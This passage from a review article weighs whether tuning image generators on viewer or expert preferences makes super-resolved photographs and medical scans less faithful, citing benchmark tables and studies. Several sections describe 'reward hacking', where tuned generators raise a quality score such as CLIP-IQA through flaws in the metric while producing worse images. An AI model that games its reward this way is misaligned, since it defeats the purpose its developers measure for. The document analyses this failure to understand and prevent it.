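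They mixed the two kinds of score because generators tuned only on full-reference scores tended to smooth detail away, while those tuned only on no-reference scores could hallucinate detail. Both results fit the constructed example. However, the evidence is a set of example images rather than a count of false structures, so it doesn't show how often either failure occurs.

With the mixed reward, the two generators gained about equally in appearance but differed in pixel error. These are the results on 100 photographs degraded in the same way as the training images:

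| Score | Smaller, before | Smaller, after | Larger, before | Larger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 22.46 | 21.48 | 21.26 | 21.27 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.545 | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.427 | 0.426 | 0.419 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 71.66 | 74.87 | 72.28 | 75.06 |
| Q-Align (higher is better) | 4.25 | 4.55 | 4.43 | 4.71 |

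The smaller generator lost almost 1 decibel of PSNR, equivalent to about 25% more squared error, while the larger one lost nothing. On RealSR, a set of real camera photographs, the smaller generator lost 1.1 decibels and the larger one lost 0.1. *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger generator again and found that its PSNR on RealSR was slightly higher after tuning, at 24.51 decibels against 24.42. Tuning for appearance therefore doesn't have to increase pixel error.

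The improvement in LPIPS is weaker evidence of fidelity than it looks, because LPIPS was part of the reward. Another full-reference score in the reward, AFINE-FR, got worse for both generators on the same 100 photographs. An average can rise while one of its parts falls, so a mixed reward that includes fidelity may not improve every measure of it.

Ten participants saw a degraded photograph with outputs from before and after tuning, and preferred the tuned version 67.5% of the time for the smaller generator and 69.5% for the larger. They did not see the original photograph, so they could not check whether the added detail was real. They preferred the smaller generator's tuned outputs even though tuning had raised its average pixel error.

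Wu, Sun and colleagues also give examples in which tuning corrected false detail. In one, the larger generator had put a nine on dice that showed a six, and the tuned version restored the six. These examples are hand-picked, but they count against the view that tuning for appearance can only make images less faithful. A judge of appearance can help to correct a garbled die because it looks wrong, but would find it much harder to catch a neat five in place of a six.

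Tuning also made the quality scores of repeated outputs more alike. Over ten runs per photograph, the standard deviation of the MUSIQ score fell from 1.79 to 0.81 for the smaller generator and from 2.15 to 0.93 for the larger. Wu, Sun and colleagues count this as greater stability, which is reasonable for a photo app. In a scan it could be misleading, because the measurement is still consistent with just as many different images. However, these figures only measure the spread of scores, and the content of the images may vary more or less.

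Song and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the reward no longer uses the true photograph. They tuned the larger generator with three rewards: LPIPS, a no-reference quality score, and a judge model trained on human rankings. The people who did the ranking could see the low-resolution input and were told to consider whether the added detail agreed with it.

When Song and colleagues removed LPIPS and kept the other two rewards, all six no-reference scores in their test reached their highest values, with MUSIQ at 74.55, compared with 71.70 under the full reward. But the LPIPS distance from the true photograph rose to 0.403, compared with 0.338 before any tuning and 0.320 under the full reward. The generated details also drifted further from the input. A reward model trained to score agreement with the input was therefore not enough to prevent the drift, at least when a second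 reward favoured sharpness.

### When the score rises and the images get worse

Lamba and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for when a generator earns a higher reward through flaws in the score, without producing better images. Using a score as a training target creates this risk because a score that ranks ordinary outputs sensibly may still be high for strange images that the untuned generator would rarely have produced.

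In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in super-resolution. They tuned three generators using only CLIP-IQA, a no-reference score, and tested them on four sets of real photographs. CLIP-IQA rose in all 12 comparisons. The other three no-reference scores fell in all 12, and LPIPS got worse in all six comparisons where true images existed. For the generator DiT4SR on RealSR, CLIP-IQA rose from 0.550 to 0.596, but MUSIQ fell from 68.1 to 66.8 and LPIPS worsened from 0.319 to 0.332. The images had local defects and an unrealistic "painterly" look. The problem persisted across three training methods, including DPO.

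They attribute the failure to scoring a whole image with one number, since the CLIP-IQA score hardly changes when a small region is distorted. Their replacement also produces a map of local defects. To train it, they pasted regions from super-resolved images into real photographs, creating 30,000 examples with known defect locations. Tuning DiT4SR with this reward improved LPIPS on RealSR to 0.302 and MUSIQ to 70.9.

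A better reward can therefore prevent much of the damage. But during tuning, this reward model scores the output without comparing it to the input or the true photograph. It can detect typical generated defects, but not a natural-looking structure in the wrong place, which is the more dangerous error in medical images.

Selecting among candidate images can have similar effects without retraining. In *Iterative Inference-time Scaling with Adaptive Frequency Steering for Image Super-Resolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) generate ten candidates at each denoising step and use a score to choose which one to develop. When they replaced CLIP-IQA with another no-reference score, MANIQA, the MANIQA result rose from 0.484 to 0.605 and PSNR fell from 24.05 to 23.10. Choosing by MUSIQ also raised the MUSIQ score and lowered PSNR, to 23.29. Both PSNR values were still slightly above the generator's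 23.01 without selection, perhaps because the method also averages coarse structure across several candidates.

They use the term "reward hacking" for a different result, in which LPIPS was the only reward. Because no true image is available when the program is in use, LPIPS compared each candidate with the program's own output from the previous round. This gave the best LPIPS of the four reward schedules they tried but the lowest PSNR. Full-reference scores are therefore open to the same problem, at least when the reference isn't the true image.

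The same experiments contain the best evidence against a simple link between selection and error. In one comparison, Zhang, Li and colleagues ran each generator ten times and kept the output with the best mixed score. Across three generators and four sets of photographs, this raised PSNR in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.07 to 0.32 decibels, probably because some outputs were poor in every respect and the score removed them. The pick-of-eight example leaves out this benefit because all its samples are equally good. A reward that mixes appearance with some form of comparison may therefore make a flawed generator more accurate on average, though a higher average PSNR doesn't rule out new errors in small structures.

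### From photographs to scans

One reason for caution in applying these results to scientific images is that the rewards were mostly automatic stand-ins for human taste. Song and colleagues compared several scores with human rankings of super-resolved photographs. Human annotators agreed with one another 84.7% of the time, but MUSIQ matched their choices only 60.9% of the time and CLIP-IQA 54.0%, where chance is roughly 50%. A generator that exploits CLIP-IQA therefore shows a weakness in that score, and real viewers might have rejected its painterly images. Viewers would probably make different errors, such as preferring crisp edges that are false.

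Lower PSNR is also weak evidence of invented structure, because PSNR can fall when texture is slightly out of place or an edge has moved by a pixel. *Hallucination Score* (2025) measures hallucination more directly. It gave the language model GPT-4o the low-resolution input, the output and the true photograph, and had it grade the output from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). On 276 images, GPT-4o's grades differed from the human average by about as much as individual people's did. Across a larger set of outputs from four super-resolution models, the correlation between lower pixel error and fewer hallucinations was only 0.25.

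The correlation between MUSIQ and the hallucination grade was −0.23, so images that scored better on appearance tended to contain slightly more hallucination. That supports the critics, but the link is weak, and the study compared existing outputs rather than generators before and after tuning for MUSIQ. It also graded hallucinations by how noticeably wrong they looked, so invented texture that no viewer would notice counted for little. That approach suits everyday photographs but could miss a small, convincing lesion in a medical image.

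Scans also differ from photographs in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Many versions of the grass, fur or brickwork in a photograph are acceptable, but a few false pixels in a scan can change a diagnosis. However, enforcing consistency with the measured data limits how far tuning can change a medical reconstruction, though only in the parts that the data determine.

No published study appears to have tuned a generator of scientific images for visual appeal and then counted the structures it invents or loses. The CT-to-PET work by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but its rankings rewarded fidelity, so the results can't isolate the effect of visual appeal. A direct test would be feasible in accelerated MRI, where fully sampled scans supply the reference. Researchers could tune one copy of a reconstruction network on choices that viewers made without seeing the reference,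 leave another copy untuned, and count false and missing lesions in the images from both.

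## The case that expert preference makes images more accurate

The case for tuning on expert preferences rests on the years of training a pathologist brings to judging a generated cell. Medical training sets often contain only a few thousand labelled images. A generator can learn the general look of a cell from them without learning which kind of nucleus belongs to which kind of cell. Scores for error and realism don't account for biology, so they can miss the mistake. *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of synthetic bone marrow cells that scored well on standard realism measures but had the wrong colour or a misshapen nucleus.

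They add that generators make too many kinds of unpredictable mistakes for anyone to write a penalty for each one in advance, whereas a specialist can recognise a mistake on sight. Expert judgements would then be a second source of knowledge about real anatomy, and could correct a generator's prior where there were too few training images.

### A pathologist's corrections to synthetic cells

Sun and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images of single bone marrow cells, 128 for each of 16 cell types. The model then generated images of 3,936 new cells, for which there were no true images to compare against. A pathologist saw each image with its intended cell type and flagged it if anything was wrong with the cell's size, nucleus, nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio, cytoplasm colour, chromatin pattern, inclusions or granules. A band neutrophil, for example, should have a horseshoe-shaped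 nucleus. The pathologist flagged 62% of all the images and 86% of the basophil images.

A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the pathologist's verdict from the image and the cell type. Sun and colleagues also trained it on real cells with randomly assigned type labels, and counted a wrong label as implausible. The reward model therefore learned to reject both malformed cells and well-formed cells of the wrong type. The generator's further training then minimised

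Loss = −E_synthetic[*R*(*x*, *c*) log *p*(*x*|*c*)] − *β* E_real[log *p*(*x*|*c*)]

Here *x* is an image, *c* is its cell type, *p* is the probability the generator assigns to the image, and *R* is the image's predicted plausibility. The first term makes plausible synthetic images more probable. The second term, weighted by *β*, keeps the generator close to real cells. Unlike direct preference optimization, this method needs no pairs of images.

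A pathologist then rated 400 images from the original generator and 400 from the tuned one. The share rated plausible rose from 21% to 75%, with gains for all 16 cell types. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the rater does the same job as the reward model, so the result mainly confirms that the generator learned the pathologist's preferences. The rating standard also seems to have shifted, since 38% of the original generator's images had passed in the first round. Neither round included real cells, so nobody knows how many of those the pathologist would have rejected.

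Tests that did not depend on the pathologist's opinion are more convincing:

| Images | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 68.1 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 74.8 | 43.9 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's feedback | 81.0 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Real | – | – | – | 79.0 |

Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall within the range of real ones. Recall and coverage measure how much of the variety in real images the synthetic ones include. For the last column, Sun and colleagues trained a cell-type classifier on the images in each row and tested it on real cells held out from both the generator and the classifier. F1 summarises the classifier's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

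The pathologist's feedback closed about four fifths of the gap between synthetic and real training images. Part of that gain came from the relabelled real cells, since F1 was 71.8 without them. Automatic feedback from a classifier that checked whether each cell matched its type helped much less. Accuracy also rose with the number of images the pathologist had labelled, which suggests that the labels themselves caused the improvement.

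In a further experiment, the pathologist added a distinction that the training labels lacked by sorting neutrophils into two subtypes. The distinction matters because a high share of one subtype, band neutrophils, can indicate an acute infection. The generator learned to produce either subtype on request, with about 72% accuracy.

### Checklists, classifiers and likes

To save experts' time, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Approved*, asked a dermatologist for written criteria instead of thousands of ratings. The checklists covered the location, type, shape, colour and texture of the lesions in each skin condition. GPT-4o used them to compare pairs of synthetic images and picked the image that met more criteria. Adding images from a generator tuned on these choices to a classifier's training data raised the classifier's accuracy across 20 skin conditions by 9.02 percentage points,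 and by 13.89 points when there were few real examples.

A medically trained judge doesn't guarantee this result. In *CRAFT*, Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma, a medical AI model, choose the better image in each of 1,024 pairs per dataset. Generators tuned on those choices scored lower on their composite measure of clinical content than generators with ordinary fine-tuning, for all four kinds of image tested (0.320 versus 0.354 for chest X-rays). Their own method, whose rewards include matching written descriptions and disease checklists, scored 0.401. Physicians also preferred its X-rays in a blinded comparison, and its images improved classifiers on all four datasets.

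The same experiments suggest that rewarding matches to a disease checklist may produce too many textbook cases. The tuned generator's skin images matched the checklist more closely than real photographs did, with similarity scores of 0.158 and 0.135 respectively, but real patients often lack some of the textbook signs. Chung and colleagues included similarity to a real image in the reward partly to discourage exaggerated disease.

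*JustLLMGRPO* (2026) compares general and medical feedback for generating chest X-rays. Generators tuned on general-purpose preference rewards scored between 80.5 and 138.5 on a measure of distance from real X-rays (lower is better), while a system using radiology-specific feedback scored 26.8. But the radiology-specific system changed how a language model worded the prompts, not the image generator itself, so the medical content of the feedback may explain only part of the difference.

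Some systems use no human ratings. *Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis* (2025) ranks images by how well a program trained for the intended task performs on them. In *RL4Med-DDPO* (Saremi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the generator receives a prompt such as "melanoma showing hairs", and a classifier checks the resulting skin image for two diagnoses and four incidental features: hair, gel bubbles, ink and rulers. The reward is the fraction of these six attributes that match the prompt.

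Saremi and colleagues generated about 70,000 images for evaluation. The share that contained the requested features and no others rose from 6% to 17%, measured with the same kind of classifier that had supplied the reward. Adding the images to a classifier's real training data raised its F1 score from 0.66 to 0.70 for gel bubbles and by 0.01 for hair, left it unchanged for rulers, and lowered it by 0.01 for ink. They reported no such result for melanoma, so the test does not show whether the images help with diagnosis.

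In *PrefPaint*, Bui, Phung and colleagues (2026) present a program that paints a polyp into a marked region of a colonoscopy image, and medical experts click "like" or "dislike" on the results. The experts judge the generated images by themselves, and Bui and colleagues do not state how many ratings they used to tune the program. The image collection contained 3,842 pictures of flat-based (sessile) polyps and 1,034 of stalked (pedunculated) ones.

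Twenty-eight people, including three doctors and more than 20 computer science students, rated 20 images of each polyp type from 1 to 5 on match to the prompt, realism, smoothness and overall quality. The doctors were stricter than the others, but they also preferred the tuned program. They gave it 3.7 for sessile polyps and 3.5 for pedunculated ones, and no competing program scored above 2.1.

Besides appearance, Bui and colleagues measured how much each output differed from the original image. PrefPaint had the best results, though its PSNR was only 0.02 to 0.11 decibels above that of the nearest competitor. Pixel error is an odd test here, because a new polyp can be anatomically correct without copying the one it replaced. Two of the three competing programs had not been trained on polyps, and the comparison did not include a version of PrefPaint with the same training but without the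 feedback. The effect of the feedback is therefore uncertain. Bui and colleagues propose using the images to train polyp detectors, but they did not train one.

### What an expert can judge without the true image

When a generated image is supposed to show a particular patient, it matters whether the expert rating it can see the true image. An expert who can't may still improve accuracy by rejecting anatomically impossible images.

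Suppose again that a scan leaves a 5% chance of a small lesion, but that the generator draws an impossible structure, such as a large blood vessel that stops abruptly, in 30% of its outputs. Another 66.5% look normal, and 3.5% show the lesion. A radiologist rejects every impossible image, and tuning eliminates them. Of the remaining outputs, 95% look normal and 5% show the lesion, which are the correct frequencies. The chance that an output matches the patient rises from 63% to 90.5%, although the radiologist never saw a true image.

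The other 9.5% of outputs still show a false lesion or leave out a real one. They are all anatomically possible, so the radiologist has no reason to reject any of them, but someone with the true images could identify every one by comparison. Training on those comparisons could also improve the generator in cases where the measurement shows whether a lesion is present and the generator failed to use that information.

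The same limit applies to virtual staining, in which a program colours an image of tissue as if a laboratory had dyed it. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) distinguishes low-realism hallucinations, which don't look like real stained tissue, from high-realism ones, which look real but differ from the true stain. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (2024) warns that realistic hallucinations could lead pathologists to diagnose features that the tissue doesn't have. A pathologist rating these images without the real stain could help remove low-realism hallucinations but would tend to approve high-realism ones.

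### Feedback on scans and photographs

Cone-beam CT, which dentists often use, is prone to false shading. Kang and Park (2025), in *Human-Guided Shade Artifact Suppression in CBCT-to-MDCT Translation via Schrödinger Bridge*, used expert feedback to translate these scans into images resembling ordinary hospital CT. Experts judged the quality and shading of translations from an existing network, marking 4,075 slices as good and 712 as bad. Kang and Park then trained a diffusion model to produce either kind of image, depending on the label it is given. To strengthen the effect of the "good" label, they compare the model's predictions with and without it and amplify the difference.

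In the next round, the model produced up to 54 versions of each slice. Two expert raters compared them in pairs until one was left, and the winning images were added to the training data. The raters had no hospital CT of the same patient in the same position, because matched scans are impractical to obtain. They could therefore favour an image that looked free of artefacts without being able to confirm that the tissue under the shading was right.

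The lack of true images also weakens the evaluation, which covered three patients. The new model's pixel error was 0.0030, compared with 0.0081 for an earlier method that also used human feedback. But the reference images came from the same network that supplied the new model's training targets, so a low error mostly means that the model copied that network's output well. A more independent check compared the bones in the output with radiologists' outlines. The overlap was 83.95% for the new model and 83.84% for an older network, a negligible difference.

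Kang and Park also asked the model for "bad" versions of clean slices, and it added realistic shading. They present this as evidence that users can control the model, and suggest using it to test how well other programs handle artefacts. It also means that a preference label can change the content of an image while the patient's scan stays the same. Asking for a "good" version might remove a genuine shadow in the same way.

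Cai and colleagues make the strongest claim for photographs, that preference tuning suppresses hallucinations. They compared images object by object and also had a program caption each object. Raters marked the captions that did not fit, and the generator treated those captions as descriptions to avoid. In the final evaluation, annotators preferred the tuned images to the untuned ones 73.6% of the time on one set of photographs and 75.6% on another.

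The annotators saw the low-quality input but not the true photograph. Cai and colleagues supported their claim about hallucinations with example images and automatic scores, but they did not count false details before and after tuning.

One of their experiments does test the value of a true image, though with programs as the judges. They tuned the same generator on rankings by no-reference scores, by full-reference scores, or by both. These are the results on DRealSR, a set of real camera photographs:

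| Scores used for ranking | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27.92 | 0.297 | 64.65 |
| No-reference only | 25.36 | 0.353 | 68.64 |
| Full-reference only | 28.57 | 0.286 | 62.76 |
| Both | 27.97 | 0.287 | 65.82 |

Tuning without the true photograph produced the most attractive images as measured by MUSIQ, but PSNR fell by the equivalent of about 80% more squared error. Tuning with the true photograph reduced the error by about 14% and made the images less attractive. Part of this gain is expected, because PSNR and LPIPS were among the full-reference scores used for the rankings. A human expert would have knowledge that the no-reference scores don't capture, so expert rankings could do less damage.

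*PaDIS-MRI* (Sanda, Aali and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs brain scans from about a seventh of the usual data, using a diffusion model trained on small patches of images. Three radiologists, all members of the research team, judged 60 cases. For each case, they saw the true image, which was a labelled, fully sampled scan, and three unlabelled reconstructions in random order: one from PaDIS-MRI, one from a diffusion model trained on whole images, and one from a conventional method. Each radiologist picked the reconstruction with the best diagnostic quality.

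At least two of the three radiologists chose PaDIS-MRI in 55 of the 60 cases (92%). Random choices would have produced such a majority in about 26% of cases. The radiologists said they looked for an image that could replace the full scan in diagnosis, with no hallucinated structures, no missing fine anatomy and good sharpness. The absence of hallucinated structures is fidelity in the strict sense, and they could judge it because they had the true image for comparison.

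Their choices mostly agreed with the measured error. When the two diffusion models were trained on only 25 slices, the majority preferred PaDIS-MRI in all 30 cases, and its PSNR on a separate test set was 2.5 decibels higher than the whole-image model's. With 500 slices, the majority preferred PaDIS-MRI in 25 of 30 cases. Its PSNR was 1 decibel higher, although its SSIM was slightly lower.

The study has two limits as evidence for preference tuning. Sanda and colleagues used the radiologists' choices only to evaluate the method, not to train it. Also, the best of three images could still contain false structures, which nobody counted.

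When the two diffusion models generated brains from scratch, the whole-image model drew detailed anatomy, while PaDIS-MRI produced mostly plain grey ovals. Yet PaDIS-MRI gave the more accurate reconstructions. Sanda and colleagues suggest that its simpler prior is less likely to impose false large-scale patterns on a patient's scan. A rater who saw only the brains generated from scratch would probably have chosen the less accurate model.

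### Training data and patients' scans

Plausibility can be enough for synthetic training data because the images don't have to match a particular patient. A generated basophil with one more granule than a patient's real cell can still help train a classifier to recognize basophils. The dataset needs correct labels and realistic variety, and a pathologist can judge the labels without a real image to compare against. Sun and colleagues' classifier test directly measured whether the images served this purpose.

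Variety is harder to judge one image at a time. Suppose that 10% of real basophils look unusual and a pathologist mistakenly rejects half of those. If tuning follows those verdicts exactly, only 5.3% of the synthetic basophils will look unusual, and a classifier trained on them may fail on patients whose basophils look unusual. In Sun and colleagues' data, recall and coverage, which measure variety, rose after tuning, but the checklist scores for skin images suggest that the risk is real.

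A scan must be accurate for the patient it shows, so an image that would be right for another patient can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that preferences for medical image translation should reflect position, intensity and structure. Experts could supply such preferences by comparing each output with a reference scan. Sanda and colleagues gave radiologists a reference but did not train a model on their choices. Kang and Park did train on experts' choices, but those were made without a reference. Training on choices made with a reference would test whether expert preference can make a patient's scan more accurate.

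## The case for building fidelity into the training objective

Researchers who favour building fidelity into the training objective argue that a generator adds false detail because its reward depends too little on the object being imaged, so tying the reward to the object should reduce such errors. A program can also compare an output with the true image far more often than a radiologist can, and the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's taste. These researchers force outputs to agree with the measurement, rank outputs by closeness to the true image, keep the original training loss during tuning, or reward outputs that depict the same things as the input or the reference.

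### Enforcing agreement with the measurement

If the data contain no noise, every image that agrees with the measurement has the form

*x̂* = *A*⁺*y* + (*I* − *A*⁺*A*)*z*

As before, *A* is the instrument and *y* is the measurement. *A*⁺, a pseudo-inverse of *A*, turns a measurement into an image that would have produced it. *I* leaves an image unchanged, and *z* can be any image, such as one generated by a neural network. The first part of the formula, *A*⁺*y*, comes from the data. The second part removes from *z* everything the instrument could have detected, leaving only content from the null space.

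In the two-pixel example, *A* averages the pixels and *A*⁺ copies the reading into both, so a reading of 5 gives *A*⁺*y* = (5,5). If the network draws *z* = (2,12), then *A*⁺*Az* is (7,7). Subtracting this from *z* leaves (−5,5), and adding *A*⁺*y* gives (0,10). If the network draws (12,2) instead, the result is (10,0). Both results average 5, which matches the reading.

The same holds for any *z*. Applying *A* to the formula gives

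*Ax̂* = *AA*⁺*y* + (*A* − *AA*⁺*A*)*z*

A pseudo-inverse satisfies *AA*⁺*A* = *A*, so the bracket is zero and *z* drops out. Since *y* = *Ax*, the remaining term is *AA*⁺*Ax* = *Ax* = *y*. The measurement therefore doesn't constrain the second part, so a check against the raw data will pass whatever the network puts there.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022) built a restoration method on this formula in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*. An existing diffusion model estimates the finished image at every denoising step. The method keeps the null-space part of that estimate, replaces the rest with *A*⁺*y*, adds some noise back and repeats, so that the model can blend the two parts. The model needs no retraining because only *A* depends on the instrument. The result matches noiseless data exactly, and the model only has to find a null-space part that makes the whole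 image look real.

This would limit what preference tuning could do to a scan. In fourfold accelerated MRI with a single receiver coil, a tuned generator within this scheme couldn't alter the quarter of k-space that the scanner recorded, but it could still alter the rest, where only the prior keeps the image consistent with the patient's anatomy.

Iagaru and colleagues proved that if a program's outputs always look real and always agree with the data, it cannot add a false detail larger than the "worst-case kernel size", which is roughly the largest difference between two realistic images that could have produced the same measurement. This limit depends on the instrument and on the variety of real objects, so better measurements can lower it but a better network can't. They also proved that some small false details are inevitable if a program's outputs agree with the data and are all much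 alike for a given measurement, the extreme case being a program that returns only one image.

Real measurements contain noise, so an image shouldn't match them exactly. If the true average is 4.9 and the reading is 5, the formula builds the error into the image. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compared ten diffusion methods for CT with established alternatives, and split some of the reconstructions into the two parts described above. DPS, which only nudges each denoising step towards the data, often left more of the image to the prior than ReSample, which solves for a close match. But when the data were noisy, ReSample could fit the noise and amplify it.

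On medical scans, the PSNR of another method, DDS, fell from 31.43 decibels with 40 noiseless viewing angles to 19.41 with 80 noisy ones. The PSNR of DPS fell only from 30.75 to 27.81. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure of DDS to its assumption about the type of noise. They also note that their benchmark assumes an accurate *A*, whereas a real scanner may be misaligned or badly calibrated. Strict agreement with the wrong *A* would also build that error into the image.

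SwinIR, a network trained directly on pairs of poor and good reconstructions, often had lower error than the diffusion methods. With the same 80 noisy angles, it reached 30.37 decibels, compared with 28.90 for the best diffusion method. But its images were smoother and lost fine detail. Ranking a diffusion model's outputs by fidelity is an attempt to keep the sharpness while training the model to produce images closer to the true one.

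### Preference pairs based on the true image

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in detail on CT-to-PET generation. They started with two trained generators, BBDM and CPDM, which move from the CT image towards a PET image in small random steps. CPDM also receives guidance designed for PET. For each CT slice, the generator produced 20 candidate PET images, and a program compared them with the patient's real PET image.

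The program measured fidelity in position, structure and intensity. To compare position, it marked the regions of high tracer uptake in both images and calculated their Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). It measured structure with SSIM and intensity with the average absolute error, calculated once over the whole slice and once with more weight on regions highlighted by a separate network.

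The program ranked the candidates on each aspect and averaged the three ranks. A winner needed an average rank of 5 or better and a place in the top five on at least two aspects. Losers had to meet similar conditions at the bottom of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues then kept a pair only if the winner beat the loser on all four measures, counting the two intensity errors separately. This gave CPDM 48,545 training pairs covering 12,704 of the 15,000 CT slices.

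The complete training objective is

*L* = *L*_DPO + *λL*_reg

*L*_DPO is the Diffusion-DPO loss adapted to this kind of generator. The real PET image affects it only through the ranking. *L*_reg is the generator's original training loss, which uses the real PET image directly. The weight *λ* was 11.

Zhang and colleagues tested each loss alone and then the two together. These are the results on 246 test slices, averaged over three random seeds:

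| Further training | BBDM: PSNR | BBDM: absolute error | CPDM: PSNR | CPDM: absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.34 | 711 | 24.27 | 751 |
| Preference loss only | 17.19 | 2,143 | 19.36 | 1,498 |
| Original loss only | 24.42 | 701 | 24.14 | 755 |
| Both, one fixed pair per slice | 25.02 | 626 | 24.42 | 712 |
| Both, rotating through the pairs | 25.14 | 617 | 24.30 | 727 |

With both losses, BBDM's PSNR rose by 0.8 decibels, or about 17% less squared error. CPDM gained at most 0.15 decibels, or about 3% less. Training with the original loss alone did little for either generator, so longer training alone does not explain the gains. Combining the losses improved PSNR, absolute error, SSIM and LPIPS for both generators with every seed. Rankings based on fidelity therefore added useful information, though much less for CPDM, which already had guidance designed for PET.

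### Why the preference loss needs an anchor

Training with the preference loss alone made BBDM's squared error about five times as large, even though the preferred image in every pair was more faithful on all four measures. The loss itself, not a bias toward sharp or clean images, can explain this result, because the loss can fall while the generator gets worse at both the preferred and the rejected images.

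The winners were also inaccurate. Their regions of high uptake had an average Dice coefficient of 0.51 with the real ones, compared with 0.22 for the losers. A generator that imitated the winners perfectly would still put much of the uptake in the wrong place. *L*_reg counters this by continuing to train the generator on real PET images.

Other experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the drift is hard to control through the preference loss itself. Increasing *β* makes this loss level off after a smaller change in the generator. Raising *β* from 50 to 800 in CPDM improved the PSNR after preference-only tuning from 19.80 to 23.84, still below the untuned generator's 24.27. They also tried penalising the generator whenever it got worse at the winning images. BBDM then scored 24.48, but CPDM fell to 20.51.

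In 52 of 96 batches of training examples, a small step that reduced CPDM's preference loss would by itself have increased its original loss. A combined step could reduce both losses in nearly every batch, but only if *λ* was set to give the original loss enough weight.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Another version of the training kept the original loss at the same weight and added a penalty for moving away from the untuned generator's predictions. The penalty should have limited drift further, but CPDM's PSNR fell to 21.12. The method may therefore be sensitive to details that the theory of drift doesn't cover.

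The ablation also affects how to interpret the evidence against tuning for appearance. When plain Diffusion-DPO makes a generator worse, as it did with Cai and colleagues' super-resolution models, viewers' preferences may be only part of the cause. To isolate the effect of those preferences, researchers would have to train a second generator with the same loss on pairs ranked by fidelity.

Keeping the original diffusion loss may also help preserve rare findings, which ranking by closeness to the truth tends to remove. A generator that perfectly minimised this loss would draw posterior samples, so the loss should pull the generator back towards showing each finding at its correct frequency. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

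### How measures of fidelity disagree

The same candidate had the best Dice and SSIM scores for only 15.9% of CT slices, compared with the 5% expected from random choices among 20 candidates. If one developer selected training images by Dice and another by SSIM, they would therefore choose different images for about five slices in six, even though both were selecting for fidelity.

SSIM agreed with the average absolute error more often, in 44.0% of cases, while the two versions of absolute error agreed in 59.8%. One probable reason is that SSIM and absolute error cover the whole slice, most of which has low uptake. Dice covers only the bright regions, so it can be low for an image whose background is nearly perfect. Dice also doesn't measure how bright those regions are once they pass the threshold, so an image could have an excellent Dice score but seriously misstate how active a tumour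 is.

Requiring all the measures to agree keeps the generator from being trained to prefer images that are good in one respect and bad in another, but it also removes the hard cases. If one candidate has a tumour in the right place but too faint, and another has the right brightness in the wrong place, the pair is discarded and the generator learns nothing about which error is worse. Zhang and colleagues did not tune a generator on pairs chosen by a single score, so the benefit of requiring agreement is unknown.

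### Rewarding agreement in meaning

Pixel-based scores can penalise a harmless shift in texture as much as a changed object. *Hallucination Score* tries to separate the two by having GPT-4o grade images from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). GPT-4o also explains each grade, for instance by reporting that a face has appeared where there was none.

GPT-4o is too expensive to run throughout training, and its written answers don't provide the gradients a generator needs to improve. As a substitute, the developers tested features from CLIP and DINO, two networks that convert an image into lists of numbers reflecting its content. Similarity between the features of the output and the true photograph tracked GPT-4o's grades better than the usual scores did, but only loosely. The best correlation across four super-resolution models was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for squared error and 0.17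 for LPIPS.

The main reward combined the similarity of DINO features with a small term based on MUSIQ, the no-reference quality score. The developers used it to tune two diffusion models, SeeSR and PASD. These are the results on 3,000 test images, with simple bicubic enlargement for comparison:

| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | GPT-4o's grade (higher is better) |
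|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeSR, before | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.67 | 2.99 |
| SeeSR, after | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.33 | 3.85 |
| PASD, before | 23.55 | 0.369 | 65.54 | 2.54 |
| PASD, after | 22.52 | 0.264 | 70.21 | 3.74 |
| Bicubic enlargement | 25.04 | 0.704 | 19.86 | 4.67 |

Both models hallucinated less and scored better on appearance, which supports the view that a better objective can ease the conflict. However, their pixel error increased. On real camera photographs, PASD's grade rose from 2.89 to 3.52, but its PSNR fell from 25.75 to 23.45, or about 70% more squared error. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a holiday photograph, but it may not be for a scan used to measure a tumour's size or density.

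Bicubic enlargement had the best grade because it adds almost no false detail, but it adds no real detail either. A reward for avoiding hallucination can therefore make a generator's images blurrier. When the developers used only features from DINO's last layer, SeeSR's grade rose to 4.25 but its MUSIQ score fell sharply to 31.72. Using features from earlier layers and adding the MUSIQ term restored sharpness.

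The same conflict then appeared between terms of the reward. As the developers increased the weight of the MUSIQ term from 0.01 to 0.1, MUSIQ rose from 63.81 to 73.36, but PSNR fell from 23.63 to 22.81 and GPT-4o's grade fell from 3.97 to 3.61. Developers can improve on the untuned model in both appearance and hallucination, but beyond that they still have to choose between better appearance and less hallucination.

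A reward based on squared error and MUSIQ produced the most worrying result. At one setting, SeeSR reached a PSNR of 25.63, almost 2 decibels better than before tuning, and a very high MUSIQ score of 75.0, but GPT-4o's grade fell to 1.61, near the bottom of the scale. An image can therefore score very well on both average error and appearance and still contain severe hallucinations.

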